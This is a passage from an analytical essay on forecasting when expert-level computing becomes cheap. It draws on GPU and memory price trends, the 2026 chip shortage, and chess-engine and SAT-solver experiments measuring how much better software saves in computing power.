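| AI Impacts, 1940s to 2014 | Processors, instructions | 1.5 | 15 |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | AI chips weighted by spending | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.3) | 17 (14 to 23) |
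| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Nvidia GPUs, 16-bit, not adjusted for inflation | 2.0 | 20 |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | GPUs used in machine learning, 32-bit | 2.07 | 21 |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | All GPUs, 32-bit | 2.46 | 25 |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | GPUs with the best price-performance, 32-bit | 2.95 | 29 |
| AI Impacts, 2011–2017 | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit | 3.0 to 4.8 | 30 to 48 |

A machine that costs $1 million in 2026 would cost $1,000 in 2036 at Moravec's late rate, in 2043 at Epoch's latest rate and in 2055 at the rate for the GPUs with the best price-performance. Switching between these series changes the date more than moving from one end of Epoch's 90% interval to the other. That interval also describes only how well a line fits the past three years. At the 6% a year seen in 2023 and early 2024, the same fall would take more than a century.

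The series used for a projection has to match the hardware the task runs on. A traditional chess program spends its time generating moves and following branches, which ordinary processors handle much better than a GPU's matrix circuits. The 8% annual improvement that Thompson and Spanuth report for ordinary processors after 2008 is therefore more relevant to such a program than any of the GPU series. At that rate, a thousandfold fall in cost takes 90 years. A chess program built around a neural network can benefit from the GPU trend.

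Forecasters must also decide whether to extend Moravec's series at a steady exponential rate or an accelerating one. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* projected that, over the seven years to 2030, computing would become about ten times cheaper on a steady trend and about 1,000 times cheaper on an accelerating one. The steady trend implies a 2.5-fold gain in the first two and three-quarter years, which is what Epoch measured from early 2023 to late 2025. This doesn't rule out the accelerating trend, which starts slowly, but reaching the thousandfold gain would require a further gain of about 400-fold in the remaining four and a quarter years.

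### What could slow the fall

Some of the methods behind past gains can't be pushed much further. The equipment that prints circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's chips had nearly filled that area by 2024, when the company began joining separate pieces of silicon into one processor. This allows bigger processors, but each one also uses more silicon, so speed rises more than speed per dollar. Number formats also can't get much shorter. Nvidia's newest chips already support 4-bit numbers, which can be halved only twice before reaching a single bit.

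Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew by less than 8% a year. Over ten years at these rates, a dollar buys about 30 times as much 16-bit arithmetic but only about twice as much bandwidth. The cost of a task limited mainly by memory bandwidth would therefore fall by only about half. At that rate, a thousandfold fall in the cost of bandwidth would take about 90 years.

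A chip's price also includes its maker's profit, which can change without any change in technology. Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and its margins are high enough to make Google's and Amazon's own chips look much cheaper in Epoch's figures. If competition halved Nvidia's prices, buyers would immediately get twice the computing power per dollar, equal to 1.7 years of progress at Epoch's rate. After that, prices would again fall only as fast as the technology allowed. Higher margins would have the opposite effect. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best chip was 12% faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic in 2025, but they don't expect this to threaten Nvidia's position, partly because Nvidia's software is ahead.

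The power rating of Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU has also risen, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the 2025 chip continuously costs a little under $1,000 a year. An H100, which is older and slower, cost about $26,000 to buy in 2025. Among the top chips, speed per watt has grown faster than speed per dollar, so electricity has become a smaller part of the cost of a computation. Power is more likely to slow progress by delaying new data centres than through the cost of electricity. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that demand had sharply raised prices for gas turbines and data-centre space.

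### The shortage of 2026

Epoch's series stops at the end of 2025 and so misses a sharp rise in prices. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. It also reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. If the computing a dollar buys had grown by 49% a year, the same computing would have become 55 to 70% cheaper in that time.

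Newer chips also became more expensive to rent. The hourly price of a Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in the two months to April 2026, according to an index by the data firm Ornn cited in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026). By the autumn, rental prices had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the Blackwell B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Ornn figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year.

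Buying a chip also became more expensive. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, cost about $8,565 when it came out in March 2025, and Nvidia's US marketplace listed it at $16,000 by August 2026, an increase of 87%, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. Epoch's method would not capture an increase like this, because it uses a single price across all quarters for every chip except the H100 and H200.

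Listed prices over a longer period are more mixed. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. For chips released since 2024, the median rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but the models on offer changed during those two years, so much of that increase may come from the addition of newer, faster chips.

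Listed prices can also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At a doubling time of 1.7 years, confusing the two would shift a forecast by about seven months.

So for most people who needed new capacity in 2026, the price of a fixed amount of computing rose. They couldn't avoid the increase by switching between Nvidia's main data-centre chips, because all of them had become more expensive. Companies that had long contracts or had bought hardware earlier were largely protected.

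Memory is one of the main causes. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimated that contract prices for conventional DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, rose 45 to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, and forecast a further rise of 55 to 60% in the next quarter (Evertiq, *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026*, 2026). Together, these increases would more than double the price in half a year. Memory makers had moved production towards AI servers, which left less for everyone else. SemiAnalysis adds that server makers raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of components. Some cloud companies then delayed or dropped new data centres, which made rented computing even scarcer.

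In the third quarter of 2026, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, but shipments were only about 4% higher, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price of DRAM must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier, though some of that increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive types.

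TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending grows by 50% between the two years. If so, spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%. A forecast based only on the price of arithmetic would leave out most of this capital spending.

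The effect on a cost forecast depends on how long the higher prices last. If prices stay high but hardware resumes improving at its old rate, a machine becomes affordable later than forecast. To calculate the delay, the head-start formula can be used with the factor by which prices rose replacing the chip's speed advantage.

With a doubling time of 1.7 years, the 35% price increase for the H100 sets progress back about nine months, and the 120% increase for the B200 sets it back nearly two years. If the shortage ends and prices return to trend, costs will fall unusually fast until the delay is gone.

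Forecasts from late 2026 don't show that happening soon. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect the leading makers to supply 30 to 50% less DRAM for the next two to three quarters. In November TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices would keep rising in the first half of 2027, then rise by at most 5% a quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its quarterly figures add up to a rise of 8 to 31% over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around mid-2027, which would still leave memory several times as expensive as in 2025.

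## Allowing for better software

Higher hardware prices matter less to a buyer if a new program needs less hardware for the same task. The savings from better software multiply with those from falling hardware prices, so a forecast that leaves out software progress will predict cheap expert-level machines too late. Software progress is hard to measure because new programs normally run on new computers, and a rating list shows only the combined result.

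### Swapping programs and computers

Researchers can separate the effects of software and hardware by running a new program on old hardware and an old program on new hardware. If both programs get the same computing power, the games show how much strength the new software adds, in rating points. If researchers instead slow down the better program until the two are even, the games show how much less computing power it needs. A cost forecast needs this second figure, so a forecaster who has only the rating gain has to convert it, using the number of points that a doubling of speed adds.

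In 2010, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, reported in *Final results*, posting as bob, that the current version was about 360 rating points stronger than the 1995 version on the same computer, with 30,000 games in most runs. Over the same fifteen years, faster hardware had raised the old version's speed from 20,000 positions per second on a 90 MHz Pentium to 30 million on a six-core PC. Hyatt counted this as a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, after allowing for the work lost in dividing a search among six cores. Halving the old version's thinking time lowered its rating by 76 points, and halving it again lowered it by another 88. He therefore estimated that each doubling of speed added 80 points and ten doublings added 800, which made hardware about twice as important as software.

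In *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, another chess programmer, Don, used Hyatt's preliminary results to reach the opposite conclusion. Those results put the software gain at 377 points. Crafty had been among the best programs in 1995, but by 2010 it was about 300 points behind the leader, Rybka, so Don added 300 points to the software gain. At 60 points per doubling of speed, the total of 677 points equals 11.3 doublings, or a speedup of about 2,500 times. Hyatt's figure for the hardware speedup at the time was 1,500 times.

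Don was right to add something for Rybka, because a forecaster wants to know what the best available program can do. But his conclusion depends on each doubling of speed being worth 60 points. At the 80 points that Hyatt measured, 677 points are worth only 8.5 doublings, or about 350 times the speed, and hardware again contributes more than software.

### Stockfish on the computers of the 1990s

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tried to measure directly how much computing power better software saves in chess. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but the software that would let them do it isn't yet known. Hippke had Stockfish 8, a very strong program from 2016 that doesn't use a neural network, play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. He limited the number of positions it could search but left its memory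 unchanged. He then used old benchmarks to convert search speeds into MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and MIPS into the year when PCs reached that speed.

Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 on 2019 hardware. Slowed to 68 MIPS, it played at Kasparov's level of 2850. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. With Stockfish 8, an ordinary PC could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him. According to AI Impacts, PC programs did not surpass the best human players until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish list of chess computers and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851.

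Hippke estimated that the overhang was slightly more than ten years at its widest, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. It was smaller on the slowest machines, such as the 386 PCs of the 1980s, because no program can do much with so little computing power.

He thought his estimates of computing power were within about 20%, and certainly within 50%, and his dates within two years. That looks too confident, partly because MIPS is a poor guide to chess speed. In benchmarks of Stockfish 9, a 150 MHz Pentium searches about 20 positions per second for each MIPS of its rating, while a recent AMD processor searches 47. The study also places Stockfish 8's 3000 level at a few thousand MIPS in one passage and at half the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium in another, which would be about 200 MIPS.

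In July 2021, Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeated the experiment with measured search speeds instead of MIPS. Hippke started from a rating of 3302, which Stockfish 8 had earned on a computer that searched 777,000 positions per second. With 15 minutes for 40 moves, the program had 22.5 seconds per move, enough to search 17.5 million positions. He then had it play a copy of itself with half the time, and went on halving the time twelve times. The matches had 100 games each at the longest times and 1,000 at shorter ones.

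| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 20 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

Interpolating between the rows puts Kasparov's 2850 rating at about 83,000 positions per move. The losses don't rise smoothly, so this figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

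Hippke also collected Stockfish 8's speed on real processors: 1,000 positions per second on a 386 from 1989, 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999. He concluded that the program would have matched Kasparov on 1997 hardware, three years later than he first estimated. The PC programs of the time reached that level around 2006, so the overhang was still about ten years.

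The date of 1997 is hard to reconcile with his table. At three minutes a move, searching 83,000 positions requires a speed of only 460 positions per second, less than half that of the 1989 processor. Even at 22.5 seconds a move, it requires 3,700 per second, which the 1995 Pentium exceeded. Reading the required positions per move as positions per second gives 1997, and that may be what happened. On speed alone, 1994 is better supported than 1997 and may even be too late.

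The same figures give a rough check on the size of the overhang. In 2005, the program Shredder 9 passed human level on a 1,200 MHz AMD Athlon. If search speed scales with clock speed from the 500 MHz Pentium III, Stockfish 8 would search about 300,000 positions per second on that computer, or 55 million in three minutes. It needs only 83,000 positions to match Kasparov, so it could have reached human level with about 1/660 of the computing power that Shredder used. This agrees with the two to three orders of magnitude in the first study.

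### An old program on new hardware

For the opposite test, Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* used Rebel 6 instead of Fritz, one of the leading programs of 1997, because Fritz's early versions couldn't communicate with modern testing software. Rebel played Stockfish overnight and lost all 1,000 games. This result hardly measures the gap between them. Their published ratings differ by 1,129 Elo points, and the Elo formula predicts that a program that much weaker would score only 1.5 points in 1,000 games. Rebel could be anything from about a thousand Elo points weaker to far more.

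Hippke therefore compared two versions of Stockfish, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the newer one, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Good desktop processors costing under about $1,000 had become only eight times as fast in those eight years. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing power gained it 189 points.

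How much of the gap 189 points accounts for depends on the rating list. The two versions are 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, in which versions of Stockfish play each other, and 379 points apart on a list that includes many other programs. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress in chess programs over the period and software explained the rest. The 32-fold saving is more useful for a cost forecast, because it comes directly from games in which the two versions were equally strong. It means that the computing power needed halved every 1.6 years, while the speed of desktop processors doubled every 2.7 years.

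All of these games were fast, with 30 seconds or less per game. Hippke expected the result to hold at slower speeds but didn't test it.

### Is the saving real?

Hippke gave Stockfish far more memory than a 1994 PC had, and modern chess programs use a lot of memory to store positions they have already searched. Hippke says the amount makes a difference of only a few rating points. A hobbyist who posts as bnemias provided better evidence by running Stockfish on weak hardware. In the forum thread *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, he describes installing Stockfish 6 on a modem with 16 megabytes of memory, where it searched about 4,200 positions per second. It played 14 games at forty moves in two hours against MChess, an old commercial program running on a modern PC at 300,000 positions per second. Stockfish won by 12½ to 1½. Positions per second aren't strictly comparable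 between programs, and 14 games is a small sample, but a lack of memory clearly didn't cripple the newer program.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from programs being better suited to big computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would settle this. He proposed two matches. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the new program gets only as much computing power as it needs to win. In the second, the new program runs on its own hardware, and the old program gets as much computing power as it needs to catch up. Suppose the new program can win with 1% of the old hardware, but the old program would need 10,000 times the new hardware. Software has then become 100 times more efficient at the old level of play, and the other factor of 100 comes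 from adaptation to bigger computers.

The chess results show this kind of difference. According to Hippke's curves, Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power used by the winner, Fritz. The saving has no clear limit at the level of today's best programs, because old programs can't reach that level with any realistic amount of computing power. A forecaster should therefore measure the saving at the strength the machine has to reach. If the goal is to beat a human champion, that strength is fixed, and the much larger savings at higher levels don't count.

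Programmers disagree about whether modern programs are adapted to fast computers. Developers can't play thousands of long games after every change to the code, so they mostly test in very fast games. In the same thread, a member called syzygy pointed out that a program playing very fast games on a modern computer searches about as many positions per move as it would in a tournament game on a computer a hundred times slower. Today's programs would then be well tuned for the hardware of the 1990s. Hyatt objected that nobody checks which new ideas would be better left out in fast games, because winning them isn't the goal. Another member replied that Stockfish's developers accept only changes that work in fast games, so any idea that hurt at low speed would have failed the test. Syzygy seems to be right, at least about Stockfish.

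But this method of tuning depends on modern computers. A test of 10,000 one-minute games takes a week on one processor and would take 19 years on one a thousand times slower. A 1994 PC could probably have run Stockfish well enough to match Kasparov, but programmers then couldn't have developed it this way. Christiano wanted to leave out knowledge that took more computing to produce than the old program's developers had available, or at least to measure its effect. Opening books and endgame tables, which list the correct play in positions with few pieces, are easy to leave out, and Hippke used neither in his match between the two versions of Stockfish. But nobody has removed the effect of tuning. Stockfish 13 also evaluates positions with a small neural network, and the 32-fold saving doesn't include the computing used to train it.

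Hippke's table may also understate the overhang because its ratings come from games between copies of one program. Such self-play exaggerates differences in strength, as the 631-point and 379-point gaps measured between the same two versions of Stockfish show. If it exaggerated the losses in the table by the same proportion, the slowed-down Stockfish 8 was stronger than the table suggests and would reach 2850 with about 23,000 positions per move instead of 83,000. But the starting rating of 3302 also comes from games between programs, and if it is 150 points too high on the human scale, Stockfish needs about 180,000 positions. Neither correction removes an overhang of several hundred times.

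Programs built around large neural networks lose more performance on old machines. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, the best known of them, would play at a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with half the computing power. Leela runs best on GPUs, which a 1990s PC didn't have, and an old machine may not be able to run a large network. So an overhang can be large for one kind of program and small for another. If the better software needs a new kind of chip, the computers people already own are of little use, and the machine needed to run it will become cheap only when that chip does.

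### Why the gap to Deep Blue looks so much larger

Imitating Deep Blue's chess chips on ordinary processors would take 3 million to 8 million MIPS. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level with 68 MIPS, 44,000 to 118,000 times less. Yet Hippke puts the overhang at only a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The two ratios have different starting points. The overhang compares Stockfish with earlier programs for ordinary PCs and servers, which had already reached Kasparov's level with far less computing power than Deep Blue's instruction-equivalent. Deep Junior, which drew a match with Kasparov in 2003, ran on a computer with a peak speed of about 15,000 MIPS.

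| Step | Computing power in MIPS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue to Deep Junior | 3–8 million to 15,000 | 200 to 530 |
| Deep Junior to Stockfish 8 | 15,000 to 68 | 220 |
| Deep Blue to Stockfish 8 | 3–8 million to 68 | 44,000 to 118,000 |

The step from Deep Junior to Stockfish 8 is software progress between ordinary programs, and its size is consistent with Hippke's overhang. Much of the step from Deep Blue to Deep Junior comes from how Deep Blue's instruction-equivalent was calculated, not from progress. The calculation uses about 15,000 to 40,000 instructions per position, while a good PC program in 1997 used fewer than 2,600. At that lower rate, Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second equal at most 520,000 MIPS, or 35 times Deep Junior's figure instead of 200 to 530 times.

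The remaining factor of 35 is harder to split among causes. Later programs spend much less of their search on unpromising moves, and Deep Blue's hundreds of chips repeated some of each other's work. Deep Blue may also have been stronger than it needed to be. The units add some uncertainty, since Moravec rated a typical 1997 PC at just over 100 MIPS, while the kind of benchmark Hippke used puts a 150 MHz Pentium at 282 MIPS.

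Mixing the two ratios would distort a forecast. Someone who started from Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS and allowed for a 220-fold software saving would conclude that a champion-level program needs about 14,000 MIPS, 200 times what Stockfish 8 used. If price-performance doubles every two years, the forecast date would be 15 years too late. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue's ordinary processors had about a thousand MIPS in total, so IBM could probably have left out the chess chips if it had had Stockfish 8.

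### The time-leap experiment with SAT solvers

Chess might be unusual, so it helps to look at another task. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran the same experiment with SAT solvers, which are programs that check logical formulas. They compared a 1999 PC, which had a 467 MHz Pentium III, with a 2019 server. On each machine they ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. Every solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas.

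| Average number of formulas solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Three new solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. The two sides tied at 124 formulas when counting every formula that at least one of the three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

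The table also shows why it can be misleading to assign hardware and software each a percentage of the progress. Changing only the hardware allowed 27 more formulas to be solved, and changing only the software allowed 41 more, but changing both allowed 138 more, about twice the sum of the separate gains. New solvers make much better use of a fast computer than old ones do.

Solvers differed greatly in how much they gained from the new computer. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved the most formulas on the new computer, 195, but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it strongly for modern hardware. Christiano had asked about this kind of adaptation, and a researcher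 who had tested only MapleSat19 among the new solvers would have underestimated the software progress.

The result also depends on the choice of formulas. The researchers wanted a set that old solvers could partly solve, and they left out many recent formulas because the old computer couldn't have handled them. The experiment also counts formulas solved within a time limit, so it doesn't show by what factor the new solvers reduce the computing power needed for the same result, which a cost forecast requires.

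In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran competition-winning solvers from three decades on identical computers from 2016. Newer solvers solved more formulas than older ones in all six test sets, including sets from 2002 and 2011. Progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when solvers began to simplify a formula before searching for a solution. Part of the improvement may be overfitting, since developers test new solvers on formulas from past competitions. Biere and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as their own interest in showing that the competitions work.

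### Entering software progress in a forecast

If hardware price-performance doubles every H years and the computing power that the task needs halves every S years, the cost of the task halves every T years, where

1/T = 1/H + 1/S

If H and S are both 2 years, the cost halves every year. The chess experiments give a wide range for S. The table converts Hyatt's rating points to doublings at 80 points per doubling.

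| Comparison | Period | Saving in computing power | Halving time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1995 and 2010 versions | 15 years | 23 times | 3.3 |
| The same, plus 300 points for Rybka's lead | 15 years | 300 times | 1.8 |
| Fritz and Stockfish 8, at the level of 1995 | 21 years | 50 times | 3.7 |
| PC programs of 2005 and Stockfish 8, at Kasparov's level | 11 years | 100 to 1,000 times | 1.1 to 1.7 |
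| Stockfish 3 and 13, at the level of 2021 | 8 years | 32 times | 1.6 |

With hardware doubling every two years, a thousandfold fall in cost takes 20 years if software doesn't improve. It takes 13 years if software halves the computing needed every 3.7 years, and seven years if it does so every 1.1 years. The choice of software rate therefore matters about as much as which published hardware trend is used.

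A forecast should include S only if its estimate of computing power comes from one fixed program. The historical trend for chess, a gain of 242 rating points for every tenfold increase in computing power, already includes much of the software progress, so applying S to it would count that progress twice.

For most tasks nobody has run a swap experiment. A possible substitute comes from Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that computing power explains between 49 and 94% of the improvement in five fields: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. If the rest is treated as software progress, S lies between about one and sixteen times H. Only the chess estimate can be checked against experiments, and it is too slow. Computing power explains 88% of the improvement in chess, which makes S about seven times H, or 15 years if H is two years, but the experiments found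 one to four years. Because the method attributes to computing power every software improvement that arrived at the same time as faster computers, it is useful only for the slow end of a range.

Until someone runs the experiment, it seems reasonable to use three cases: a slow one with hardly any software progress, a middle one in which software improves about as fast as hardware, as it did in the SAT experiment, and a fast one based on the best chess figures. Progress in the fast case can't continue indefinitely at a fixed level of skill. Hippke suspected that chess programs were already close to the limit of what a 1994 PC could do, and guessed that the total saving in computing power would stay below a thousandfold.

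## Dating the point at which the task becomes cheap, tested on chess

With today's cost, a hardware trend and a software trend in hand, a forecaster can work out the crossing date in one line. Suppose the machine costs C now and the budget is B. Each year, better hardware divides the cost by h and better software divides it by s. The cost then reaches the budget after

years = ln(C / B) / ln(h × s)

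In an invented example, a machine that beats the experts at some task costs $10 million to copy and a buyer has $1,000, so the cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000. At Epoch's rate for AI chips, h is 1.49, and hardware improvements alone would take about 23 years. If software also cuts the computing power needed to a third every year, the combined yearly factor is 4.47 and the wait is about six years.

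The six-year figure depends on software progress continuing at that pace. Over six years, software would reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 860. That is close to the top of Hippke's range for chess, a level chess programmers took eleven years to reach. If the reduction stopped at a factor of 100, hardware would have to supply the other factor of 100, and the wait would be 11.5 years.

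### Carrying ranges through

Each input to the formula is uncertain, so the date should be a range. The table shows the number of years until the $10 million machine costs $1,000, using the middle and both ends of Epoch's 90% interval for hardware and three rates of software progress.

| Yearly software factor | Hardware 1.36 | Hardware 1.49 | Hardware 1.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 30 | 23 | 18 |
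| 1.5 | 13 | 11.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Uncertainty about hardware progress has little effect on the estimated date if software improves quickly, but a large effect if software doesn't improve at all. Without software progress, the slow hardware rate adds seven years to the middle estimate, while the fast rate subtracts only five.

The formula uses the logarithm of today's cost, so the date is not very sensitive to it. If the true cost is $30 million instead of $10 million, the date is 2.8 years later if only hardware improves, and about nine months later in the case with the fastest software progress.

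Combining the worst value of every input gives 34 years, and combining the best gives five. That range is too wide, because its ends require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. If three independent estimates each have a 5% chance of being worse than their pessimistic value, the chance that all three are is one in 8,000. Assigning probabilities to the cases is better. If the middle software rate has a 50% probability and the other two have 25% each, there is a 25% chance of a date within seven years, a 50% chance of 10 to 13 years, and a 25% chance of 18 to 30 years. For continuous ranges, a computer can draw a random value for each input, calculate the date, and repeat this thousands of times.

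However, the cost of the first machine to beat the experts and the rate at which software improves may not be independent. The first such machine often runs a crude program on a lot of hardware, which makes it expensive but also leaves plenty of room for better software to reduce the cost. A forecaster who treats the two as unrelated will give too much weight to late dates.

### The budget is a variable

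For the same $10 million machine, buyers with different budgets face very different waits.

| Budget | Years, hardware alone | Years, with software at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0 | 0 |
| $1 million | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| $100,000 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| $10,000 | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| $1,000 | 23.1 | 6.2 |

If the buyer's budget also changes by a factor of b each year, the denominator becomes ln(h × s × b). If only hardware improves, a laboratory with $100,000 to spend would wait 11.5 years on a fixed budget, or 4.2 years if the budget doubled every year. If the budget shrinks as fast as hardware improves, h × b equals 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the laboratory can never afford the machine unless the software improves.

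Moravec estimates that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Power in MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | No figure | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
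| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

In the 1950s a few AI centres used the largest computers of the day. The results disappointed their sponsors, and military support fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War. When funding recovered in the 1980s, more groups shared it. Moravec also blames habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

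Moravec's figures don't quite cancel out. A fall from $3 million to $1,000 is a factor of 3,000, which leaves a factor of about 30 that should have appeared as faster machines. Some of it did, because the IBM 704 of the 1950s, which Moravec credits with a good fraction of a MIPS, executed only 42,000 instructions per second, a twenty-fourth of what a cheap PC managed in 1990. So the power of AI machines grew, but far more slowly than the price of computing fell. A forecast made in 1960 from price-performance alone would have overestimated the computing power available to AI programs in 1990 by a factor of thousands.

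By 1990 a machine with 1 MIPS was so cheap that researchers had no reason to spend less. From then on, the computing power behind individual programs doubled about every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a version of the same chart that runs two years longer, shows 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

Chess was the most visible exception and, like oil exploration and intelligence work, kept its access to the largest computers. Moravec lists IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel as sponsors of computer chess after 1960, because a winning machine brought millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. By his estimates, Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS in 1997, while an ordinary AI program had 500 a year later. Deep Blue therefore had 6,000 times as much computing power, a lead of more than 12 doublings, mostly because the sponsors of chess were willing to pay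 for it.

For most tasks no such sponsor exists, and the machine has to be worth its price. Moravec argued that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, and suggested a price of $1,000 for the computer. He thought nobody would devote a $20 million supercomputer to work that millions of people could already do.

The $1,000 budget is a round number for a machine that can do anything a person can. The budget for a single-task machine should reflect what the task is worth. An employer might pay $50,000 for a machine that could replace an expert who earns $50,000 a year. With a doubling time of one year, costs fall to $50,000 nearly six years before they fall to $1,000; with a doubling time of 1.7 years, the gap is nearly ten years.

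### A forecast from 1997

Suppose someone in May 1997 had used hardware trends alone to forecast when an ordinary PC would play as well as Deep Blue. Going by Hsu's tests, the best commercial program on a PC searched 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second. Deep Blue sustained 200 million, roughly 600 to 1,400 times as many, a gap of 9.2 to 10.5 doublings.

| Doubling time of PC speed | A PC matches Deep Blue's speed |
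|---|---|
| 1 year | 2006 to 2008 |
| 18 months | 2011 to 2013 |
| 2 years | 2015 to 2018 |

The budget in this forecast is the price of one PC, so no dollar figures appear. Using Deep Blue's average of 126 million positions per second in the match, instead of its typical 200 million, would make the dates eight months earlier at the fastest doubling rate and 16 months earlier at the slowest. The choice of doubling time matters much more. Someone who accepted Moravec's belief that computing power was doubling every year would have forecast a date about ten years earlier than someone who used the older rate of doubling every two years.

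The forecast also assumes that a PC program needs Deep Blue's speed to play at Deep Blue's level. In 1997 there was reason to think a PC might need even more speed, because the chess chip evaluated each position better than the PC programs did. But programmers might also find ways to play as well with a smaller search.

### Hsu's desktop champion

Hsu expected the date to come much sooner, because he planned to design a new chip. In his spring 1999 article, he announced that he was forming a company to make a consumer chess chip that could allow a desktop computer to beat the world champion in a formal match "as early as the year 2000".

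He based this on the age of the 1997 chip, which IBM had made in a 0.6-micron process, already behind the state of the art. The number is the size of the chip's smallest features. His estimate of 30 million positions per second for a redesigned chip assumed a 0.35-micron process. With a 0.18-micron process and four chess processors on each chip, he thought one chip could sustain a higher speed than all of Deep Blue.

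The two projections are consistent. If a circuit's speed rises in proportion as its features shrink, going from 0.35 to 0.18 microns would raise a processor's speed from 30 million to 58 million positions per second. Four such processors would search up to 233 million positions per second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. They could therefore lose only about 14% of their combined speed to dividing the search and still match Deep Blue.

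The chip that could search 30 million positions per second would probably have been weaker than Deep Blue. Parallel search is inefficient, so Deep Blue's chips together were only as effective as 38 to 58 chips without those losses, or 95 to 145 million positions per second. A single new chip would have had a fifth to a third of that speed. At 60 to 75 rating points per doubling of speed, it would have played 100 to 170 points below Deep Blue, which is strong grandmaster level but not enough to make it the favourite against Kasparov. In the slides for his lecture on the chip, Hsu suggested plugging a small array of chips into the PC if one wasn't enough.

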